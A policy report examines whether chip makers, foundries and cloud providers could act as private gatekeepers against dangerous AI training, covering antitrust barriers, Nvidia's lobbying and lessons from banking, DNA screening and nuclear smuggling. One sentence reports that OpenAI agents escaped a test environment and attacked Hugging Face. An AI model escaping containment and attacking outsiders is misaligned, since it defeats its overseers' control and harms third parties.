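A foundry knows how many AI chips it has made and for which designer. In a private coalition, TSMC could refuse to manufacture for designers that had not accepted the coalition's limits, and could give its production totals to an auditor to compare with the number of chips that data centers report. BIS's list of approved designers already works roughly this way, with trustworthiness on export controls as the condition of entry. A coalition could set a different condition, such as a promise to check what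 buyers do with the chips, but TSMC would still depend on the designers to keep that promise. Nvidia is an approved designer, and the Nvidia chips that smugglers took to China began as legitimate orders at TSMC.

A refused customer may also find another foundry. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips of the 7-nanometer class and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called that estimate conservative. About 80 dies of 665 square millimeters fit on a wafer, so the three million dies in Heim's estimate would take roughly 37,500 wafers, less than a month of that capacity. In practice SMIC would need much longer, because more of its dies are defective and it has other customers. Epoch AI thinks the defects are probably why Huawei shrank the dies in the Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimeters, since a smaller die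 is less likely to contain one.

TSMC can't do anything about chips that SMIC makes. The toolmakers have some influence, because SMIC still uses imported machines that need parts and repairs, but they can't withhold support only for the production of Ascend dies.

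## Would firms make such commitments without a law, and keep them?

Nearly all the checks described so far are backed by law. Cloud operators ask who owns their customers because BIS can demand the answer, and TSMC counts transistors because it could be fined for shipping the wrong chip. No law requires these companies to refuse a customer who is building a dangerous general agent. A company that did so anyway would give up money to enforce a limit that its competitors could ignore.

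### What a refusal costs the company that makes it

Much of the care that suppliers take comes from fear of penalties like those in the Sophgo and Applied Materials cases. Breaking a purely private promise carries no such penalty. A cloud operator that quietly hosted a training run it had promised to refuse might face embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had misled investors, but BIS would have no case against it.

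A company may also accept a mild limit to head off a harsher one. After long resisting mandatory chip tracking, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate. Eastland reports that Congress was by then close to ordering the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This motive depends on the threat of legislation, so it would fade if Congress lost interest.

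Customers' trust could push a company toward such commitments or away from them. A bank may like a cloud provider that turns away dangerous users but not a supplier that studies its workloads. Some executives' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe also matters, though such executives are more common at AI developers than at toolmakers.

The main reason a firm would break a commitment is lost sales. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, and ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. Directors also have to justify such losses to shareholders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists fiduciary duties, which require directors to act in the company's interest, among the legal risks for companies that agree to slow AI development.

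Refusing a customer costs a company very little during a shortage. If Nvidia turns away a buyer of 10,000 chips while others are waiting, it can sell them to the next buyer at about the same price. A cloud operator with a full data center is in the same position. Promises that companies make while chips are scarce will therefore be harder to keep when some machines are idle.

### How much supply a refusal removes

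When a company refuses to sell to a customer, the customer's supply falls only by the amount that rivals do not replace. If the company refuses to sell 100 chips and rivals supply 70, the customer loses 30.

Suppose there are four clouds with a million H100s each and, for simplicity, no neoclouds. All four promise to refuse training runs above some limit. A developer wants 60,000 H100s, enough for a run of nearly 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The last row of the table covers a different case, in which a factory asks ASML, the only supplier, for the machines to make 60,000 advanced chips.

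| Case | Chips refused | Chips replaced | Cut in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four clouds keep the promise | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| One cloud defects and has 100,000 idle chips | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| One cloud defects and has 15,000 idle chips | 60,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| ASML refuses, and the factory makes a tenth of the chips on older machines | 60,000 | 6,000 | 54,000 |

In the second row, the developer still gets all the capacity it wants, even though the clouds that keep the promise own 75 percent of the total. The outcome depends on how much spare capacity the cloud that breaks it has.

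The third row looks much better, but the improvement is mostly a delay. A developer with 15,000 chips could finish the same run in 360 days instead of 90. The defector could also find more chips by dropping less profitable customers or waiting for deliveries. If its total chip stock grew at the recent worldwide rate of about 2.5 times a year, it would add 45,000 chips in less than three weeks.

The money makes defection tempting. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 60,000 chips bring in about $1 billion a year. If the other three clouds are refusing the developer, the fourth is its only possible supplier and can charge extra. If one cloud has already defected, refusing achieves nothing and loses the sale. So a cloud with idle chips earns more by defecting either way. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and others that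 describes the same problem among AI developers.

Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes keep such commitments despite the incentive to cheat, because each expects the others to retaliate if it does. But the others can retaliate only if they notice the cheating. Cloud companies keep even their regional chip counts confidential, and a company that cheated would be unlikely to announce its new customer.

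No other company sells EUV machines, so no competitor would profit if ASML refused to sell to a factory, though ASML would still lose the sale unless another factory bought the machine. ASML's promise would be easier to keep than a cloud provider's and would have much more effect. But if ASML broke it, the cut in the last row would fall from 54,000 to zero, whereas if one of four cloud providers defected, the other three might still block part of an order.

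TSMC is somewhere in between. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but a designer would have to rework its chip for their processes, which usually takes a year or more. Rivals would replace very few of the chips TSMC refused to make in the first few months, but they could replace a good deal over several years, partly because the refused customers would be paying for their expansion. Nvidia and AMD make a version of this argument when they say that broad export restrictions would speed up China's own chip development. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but SMIC's growing capacity gives the claim some support.

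### Promises about a company's own models

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so at least four of the original signatories had not published one. Most of the large developers did publish frameworks, but they can change the thresholds they set.

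According to Transformer, Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Transformer reported, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul. Its reasoning closely follows the replacement model, in which the others carry on if one developer stops. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

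Developers have voluntarily held back after a scare. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI then paused some training and work on its next model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to give outside evaluators employee-like access. These steps burdened the companies, and no law required them. But OpenAI was dealing with a danger inside its own systems, and neither company had to turn away a paying customer.

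The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also does not cover customers. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, it calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It isn't clear why. TSMC and ASML did not sign either, though an accord on controls for AI models would have given them little to do.

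Two of the seven companies in the largest coalition considered above signed, and neither promised anything about who may buy or rent its chips.

### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia's lobbying better shows how much it values its freedom to sell. The GAIN AI Act would have required companies seeking licenses to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern to certify that they had met American demand first, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. The Senate passed it in October 2025 despite the industry's efforts to block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). Nvidia then led a successful campaign, with White House backing, to keep the measure out of the final defense bill.

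At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million (Banks's own figure) and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, though he had done so in front of reporters a year earlier.

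Nvidia's stated objection was that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Did Amazon And Microsoft Just Turn On Nvidia?*. If that was true, the requirement should have cost Nvidia little beyond paperwork. Its campaign against the bill suggests it expected to lose sales or feared stricter rules would follow. Competition with AMD can't explain the opposition because the bill also applied to AMD, though Huawei might have gained.

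Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Amazon privately told Senate staff that it did too. Both stood to get preferential access to scarce chips. Their support shows that large companies will back limits whose costs fall on a supplier, but accepting limits on their own sales would be a much bigger step.

Nvidia continued to lobby against chip restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of pressure from Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On the day Huang signed the White House accord, Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to get new chip restrictions removed from the next defense bill. The companies wanted to change particular provisions, not undo all controls on China, according to Asianet Newsable's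 *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

Nvidia has fought hard against bills that would make it give up sales, which is a reason to doubt that it would give them up voluntarily. But companies often lobby against laws, and a company can oppose a law and still keep its own promises. The bills also concerned competition with China, so Nvidia might feel differently about a limit on dangerous AI that applied everywhere.

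### Has a chokepoint company given up much money?

The public record does not seem to contain a convincing case, that is, one where a chokepoint company refused a large, legal sale because it disapproved of how the customer would use the product. A few cases come close.

In November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped selling H200 chips to China, although it had licenses to do so. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, which would be worth about $26 billion at $30,000 each. But none of the chips had shipped by then, so something was already holding up the trade. Nvidia gave no public reason for the halt, which came during a scandal over its dealings with Megaspeed and a push in Congress for tougher controls.

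Nvidia cut off Megaspeed long before the government blacklisted the company, which may be the best example of a supplier acting early. But the Commerce Department had just asked for Nvidia's sales records, which gave Nvidia's lawyers good reason to worry. Nvidia was also selling nearly everything it could make, so it could probably sell the same chips to someone else.

Among cloud providers, Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after its employees protested. The law firm Jones Walker describes the withdrawal as voluntary. The contract was small by Google's standards, and its policy against such work didn't last. In May 2026 Google was one of eight companies that agreed to deploy their AI on classified military networks for "lawful operational use", according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). More than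 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal.

Anthropic faced harsher consequences for a refusal than any of these companies, but it is a developer that rents its chips from others. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro 2026) describes how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous targeting, even though the Defense Department threatened to cancel its contract. The government then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and tried to stop federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it, according to *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul 2026). Anthropic sued, and Raul signed a court brief supporting it.

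Eight companies signed with the Pentagon in May, and Anthropic was not among them. Its refusal shows that a company will sometimes accept serious losses out of conviction, but also that one refusal can change little when there are eight other suppliers.

### Why rival clouds can't simply agree

The clouds could solve the replacement problem with a binding agreement to refuse the same customers, but competition law makes this risky. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

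A company can refuse a customer on its own. But according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance, competitors that agree to refuse a particular business may be running an illegal boycott, especially if they have market power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own most of the world's AI compute, so they would have trouble arguing that they lack market power.

The firms' best defense against an antitrust claim might be their motive. Bona Law's *Does the Group Boycott Violate the Antitrust Laws?* (2018) explains that the Supreme Court limits the boycott doctrine to commercially motivated boycotts, and a refusal to host a dangerous training run doesn't look commercial. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models. If they jointly refused to host a start-up that was training a general agent, they would also be shutting out a competitor, and the start-up's lawyers would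 say that was their motive.

A safety argument may not help either. An engineers' association once defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. As Felstead recounts, the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. He thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who aren't bound by federal enforcement policy.

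Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause agreement work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists. The same is true of joint refusals. Each cloud provider could instead sign a separate contract with an independent auditor, who would decide which training runs broke the limit. Felstead considers a design like this for AI developers easier to defend but not safe, because one company's output would still depend on commitments its rivals had made.

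Upstream companies have less of an antitrust problem, because ASML, TSMC and Nvidia mainly buy from and sell to one another. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to conditions that a supplier puts on its own customers. But a supplier can also organize a boycott. The FTC took action against a toy retailer that got several manufacturers to agree, in parallel, not to supply discount stores with a full range of toys. If Nvidia collected promises from every neocloud not to serve a named developer, that might look uncomfortably similar.

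The existing protections don't fit joint refusals well:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research and production. A joint refusal to sell is neither, and Holland & Knight calls the act's protection for slowdown agreements only partial.
- A 2014 federal policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts this with competitively sensitive information, including information about customers. A shared register of large cloud orders would consist mostly of the sensitive kind.
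- A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter stating whether the department would challenge it. Courts may find the letter persuasive, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Never Bad Mouth Synergy* reports. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new ones. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, replied that new guidelines would fill a gap.

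By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a broad exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects that established companies want protection from new competitors. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any developer who had a concern.

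Congress has considered a narrower proposal from Senators Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The proposal was part of the defense bill by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described, it would let one cloud provider warn another about a dangerous customer, but it wouldn't let them agree to refuse that customer.

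The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow the technology down. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute that requires companies to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. An American statute or exemption would not remove the antitrust risk for ASML or for cloud providers' business in Europe, where the European Commission enforces its own competition rules.

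## What happened when other industries used private gatekeepers?

Cloud and chip companies would find it hard to refuse dangerous customers alone, because a rival could take the sale, and refusing them together could break competition law. Banks, DNA manufacturers and suppliers of nuclear equipment have faced similar problems for decades, some with much more legal backing than others.

### When gatekeepers work

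The standard account comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize someone who was neither the main culprit nor the main beneficiary of misconduct, but who could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate. An accountant who signs off on a client's false books is a typical example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

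- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer.
- Private companies don't have enough reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A developer whose system caused a catastrophe could never pay for the damage, so the threat of punishment afterward would not be enough to deter it. Nvidia's lobbying and Anthropic's weakened pledge suggest that private incentives are also too weak. Whether compute companies would make good gatekeepers therefore depends mostly on whether they can stop a determined customer and how much it costs to spot one. Kraakman also counted the burden gatekeeping puts on innocent customers.

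He distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper can do. A whistleblower reports suspicious clients to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to monitor and influence its behavior. ASML and TSMC are mostly limited to being bouncers. A cloud operator that hosts a developer for years could be a chaperone, but its main task under the US remote-access rule is to check who owns the customer, which is a bouncer's job.

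Gatekeeping also fails when no intermediary is left to act as gatekeeper. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose software let people share copyrighted files, but Zittrain thinks the ruling had no practical effect on how widely such software spread or was used. The newest file-sharing networks often had no central service that anyone could shut down. An openly released AI model running on its user's own machine poses the same difficulty.

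### Banks and criminal money

KYC is a legal duty for banks. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), a US bank must understand its relationship with each customer, build a risk profile, keep it up to date and watch for suspicious transactions. It must also appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and arrange independent tests of its program.

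If a flower shop that usually deposits $20,000 a month suddenly receives $400,000 from a company abroad, its bank should notice and investigate. If the bank can't find an innocent explanation, it should report the payment to the government, and it may close the account. Regulators punish banks that do this badly. A University of Chicago dissertation by Huang mentions an $85 million fine against the London-based bank HSBC for poor monitoring and risk assessment.

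These duties come from national law, but national laws resemble each other because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that a group of large economies set up in 1989 without a treaty. The FATF describes its recommendations as the recognized global standard against money laundering (FATF 2022). UN treaties separately require states to make laundering a crime. Some people who want an international body for compute have taken an interest in the FATF's method.

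The FATF can't fine anyone. Its assessors visit each country to test whether it has adopted the required laws and whether those laws get results, as RUSI's *Boosting the FATF's Global Asset Recovery Responses* explains. Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on a "grey list". The worst cases go on a blacklist, which in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF also assesses powerful countries, and will publish its assessment of the United States in December 2026.

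The FATF doesn't require banks to treat every customer from a grey-listed country as high-risk, so much of the pressure on these countries comes from private banks' own caution. Foreign banks may examine a listed country's payments more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on the list. To get off it, the government strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on who owns companies, and increased prosecutions. The FATF removed the country on 30 October 2026.

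This system has spread rules widely, but its measured results are poor. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, the FATF's president until June 2026, said countries confiscate less than 2 percent of the proceeds of crime worldwide, according to Hearty's *FATF President Says Countries Are Not Confiscating The Proceeds Of Criminal Activity*. The Royal Gazette cites an estimate from Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime of less than 1 percent. In the world's least developed countries, assessors rated 84 percent of outcomes as low in effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

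The confiscation figures count only money that police and courts seize. They don't include cases where a drug dealer couldn't open an account or gave up a scheme because of the paperwork. So bank checks may well stop more than 2 percent of criminal money, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate of how much more.

The costs are easier to see. Surveys have put worldwide spending on financial-crime compliance at around $200 billion a year, though many of these surveys come from companies that sell compliance services. Banks also drop customers who have done nothing wrong. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somali families relied on to receive money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil had to go to court to delay the closure. In its October 2026 statement on Myanmar, the FATF warned against letting stricter controls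 disrupt humanitarian aid, nonprofit work or remittances.

Banks behave this way because they can face large fines for keeping a launderer but rarely pay anything for dropping an honest charity. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. Banks therefore have reason to drop small customers who look risky and to give large, profitable ones the benefit of the doubt. A cloud operator facing similar penalties would have the same reasons, and a start-up with an unusual project would be the easiest customer to drop.

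### DNA orders

A company that makes synthetic DNA gets more useful information than a payment provides, because the customer sends it the exact sequence to build. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, describes the usual process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The manufacturer compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds something dangerous, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

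DNA synthesis companies adopted screening voluntarily after some bad publicity. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a London apartment, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2009 the five largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and promised to screen every gene order with a common protocol. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) put their combined market share at about 80 percent. Later estimates of the share that consortium members screen are about the same.

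That is more than the 62 percent of AI compute that the four large clouds own, but it has not been enough. In one test, researchers ordered fragments that together could be used to rebuild the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and 36 of 38 providers shipped them. Each provider saw only its own fragments and could not know that others were supplying the rest. The researchers were trying to get past the screening, so the test is weak evidence of how often providers catch careless customers, but it does show that a careful customer can split an order without much trouble. A Chinese company could similarly split a chip rental among five cloud operators.

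Competition also weakens the consortium. Some companies, many of them outside the United States, skip screening to save money, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says this gives them a market advantage. Gammack, who works in the industry, says screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a provider that doesn't screen may win the sale. He calls the present system "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to make screening compulsory. He may be right, but a company that already pays for screening also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for it.

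On 5 November 2026, seventeen years after the consortium formed, the US government made part of this mandatory. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by October 2027. The government is acting as the researchers' funder, so a DNA company with no federally funded customers can ignore the policy.

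Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it requires screening only for sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. It also doesn't cover researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines already in use, since the policy covers only new ones and encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Stanford's Drew Endy questioned whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to carry out much of the work, will get the money for it.

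A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should use such a law to cover everyone the November policy leaves out. California is considering a similar law.

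Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American requirements could spread without diplomacy, because foreign companies will adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. That is plausible given the size of the market. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts the American share of the worldwide industry at 55 percent. But a foreign supplier with few American customers would have little reason to change.

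### A. Q. Khan's suppliers

Export laws have backed suppliers of nuclear equipment for much longer, but a private smuggling network still got past them for decades. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company tied to Urenco, the European uranium enrichment consortium. He stole designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and used them to build Pakistan's program. The Dispatch (2021) reports that he exploited weak European and Japanese export controls to buy parts and materials. Pakistani officials later admitted buying through offshore companies that claimed a civilian purpose, according to exportcontrols.info. Khan's network later sold nuclear equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

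The Libyan order, for 10,000 centrifuges, was the most ambitious. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, that many could enrich enough uranium for nearly 15 bombs a year. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* puts the number of parts at around a million, or about 100 per machine.

The Khan network divided production among workshops, so no single company had to make anything that was obviously a centrifuge plant. Investigators identified roughly half a dozen key workshops, each chosen for the kind of component it could make, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The best known was Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia, part of an oil and gas group. Its parts went to a company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*.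 SpaceWar reports that finished items went to Dubai with false end-user certificates (documents that state who will use the goods) and were repackaged there for Libya.

Malaysian police concluded that splitting the work among companies and countries, and disguising the destinations, had hidden the size of the operation. Suppliers of raw materials had some clues. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) describes hundreds of tonnes of partly machined aluminum tubes and rods for the project. A supplier could see that the order was large and the shape unusual, much as TSMC could see that Sophgo had ordered a very large die. But aluminum tubes have many innocent uses, and the buyer was a real engineering company.

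It took governments to stop the trade. After a tip from Western intelligence, Italian authorities seized the fourth Malaysian shipment from a German ship, the BBC China, in October 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later.

Export law had at least forced Khan's buyers to hide, which slowed them down and raised their costs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in the 1970s, lets supplier states agree on which goods to control, though each state enforces the list through its own law. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) found that Khan's network had recruited suppliers even in some of the group's member states. Malaysia was not a member and had no comprehensive export-control law at the time. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to adopt such controls, and Malaysia passed its law in 2010.

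Iran and Libya both came close to having production-scale enrichment plants before the world found out, even though both were under international inspection. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that export controls may not always slow a program long enough for inspectors to do their part.

### Where the comparisons break down

| | Banks | DNA manufacturers | Nuclear-related suppliers | AI compute |
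|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gatekeepers | Thousands | Dozens, with about 80% of the market in one consortium | Many, since ordinary workshops can make parts | One EUV toolmaker, one leading foundry, a few designers, four large clouds, dozens of neoclouds |
| Ease of switching | High | High, and customers can split orders | High for most parts | Very low for EUV machines, higher for clouds with idle chips |
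| Visibility of misuse | The payment, rarely the crime behind it | The sequence, unless someone splits or redesigns it | One part at a time | The amount of computation, rarely its purpose |
| Legal backing | National laws in nearly every country | Voluntary from 2009, binding on some US buyers from 2026 | National export laws, with uneven enforcement | Export controls aimed mainly at China, none aimed at dangerous AI in general |
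| Result | Less than 2% of criminal proceeds confiscated | 36 of 38 providers shipped fragments in a test | Libya received parts until a seizure in 2003 | About 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China, on Epoch AI's central estimate |

The comparison with banks probably makes a cap on very large training runs look harder to enforce than it would be. A launderer can divide $10 million into thousands of small payments, but a developer that divided a frontier training run among thousands of small accounts would lose most of its speed. A cloud provider also has far more time to react than a bank, because a large training run takes weeks. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, cited Thai cases in which stolen money left the financial system in three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realize what had happened.

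But societies tolerate a failure rate in banking that would be unacceptable for a limit on dangerous AI. If banks miss most criminal money, crime remains profitable, which is a familiar harm. If cloud providers catch 49 of 50 forbidden training runs, the one they miss might cause the disaster that the limit was meant to prevent.

The main difference with DNA is that a manufacturer can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, whereas there is no equivalent list of dangerous training runs. This advantage may be shrinking, since Gammack warns that AI can help someone redesign a sequence so that it keeps its dangerous function but no longer resembles anything on the list. However, a laboratory can buy a benchtop machine and make its own DNA, and no such machine exists for advanced AI chips.

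AEI also argues that a DNA screening mandate is unlikely to let big companies shape the rules against small ones, because the market is fragmented and cheap screening tools are available. This argument would not carry over to compute, because cloud computing is much more concentrated and checking what a training run is for would be neither cheap nor simple.

Khan could replace a cautious German supplier with a Malaysian machine shop because many companies can cut metal precisely, but ASML's customers have no such alternative. In that respect, an AI regime starts from a much stronger position than nuclear export controls did. However, nuclear suppliers guarded a small trade in specialized goods, while companies sell millions of AI chips a year for legal purposes, and smuggled chips look the same as legal ones.

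Gatekeepers also have trouble controlling anything that people can copy. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that the network's centrifuge designs and know-how remained after many of its members had been arrested or put out of business. Turning stolen designs into centrifuges still takes a factory, skilled machinists and several years, but anyone with enough chips can run a stolen AI model.

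## What harm can private gatekeepers do when they use their power?

Banks, DNA manufacturers and nuclear suppliers mostly failed by serving customers they should have turned away. Gatekeepers can also do harm by refusing customers who have done nothing wrong, as Barclays did with the money-transfer companies that Somali families relied on. Compute companies have a shorter record, but the US rule of November 2026 has produced some evidence.

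### Refusing too many customers

Within about a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other server makers to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Buyers did not know whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained of "no guidance on execution" and said nobody knew how to apply for a license. Nvidia had a lot to lose, since its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, though some of that came from Taiwan and China.

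Export rules required much of the halt. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license to enter these four countries or Brazil, whoever will use them. Shipments are exempt if the buyer or user has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the shipment. So Nvidia could not lawfully have kept supplying a Malaysian phone company without a license. It overblocked only if it also stopped shipments that the rule allowed. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) names one possible case, Firmus, a neocloud that is building Malaysian data centers for OpenAI and renting capacity to Meta. Both customers are American, so some of those servers may have qualified for the exemption. The Wall Street Journal expected shipments to resume once Nvidia had tightened its checks on partners, according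 to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*.

Uncertainty about whether past contracts were legal gives companies another reason to turn away more customers than the rules require. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described rentals to Chinese customers in Southeast Asia as perfectly legal, often under contracts of five to seven years. BIS now says that some of these arrangements had needed a license since 2023, though Morrison Foerster calls this claim about earlier deployments contestable. An operator that can't tell whether last year's contract was legal may drop all its Chinese customers, including those far below the threshold. Early in November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close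 loophole*.

The harm fell both on companies the rule was aimed at and on bystanders. Lenders held back about $500 million of credit from Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, listed phone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips among the bystanders. He also expected delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. The damage to whole economies looks modest. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption with a quarter of construction postponed, would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. Malaysia's economy had just grown 5.5 percent in a quarter.

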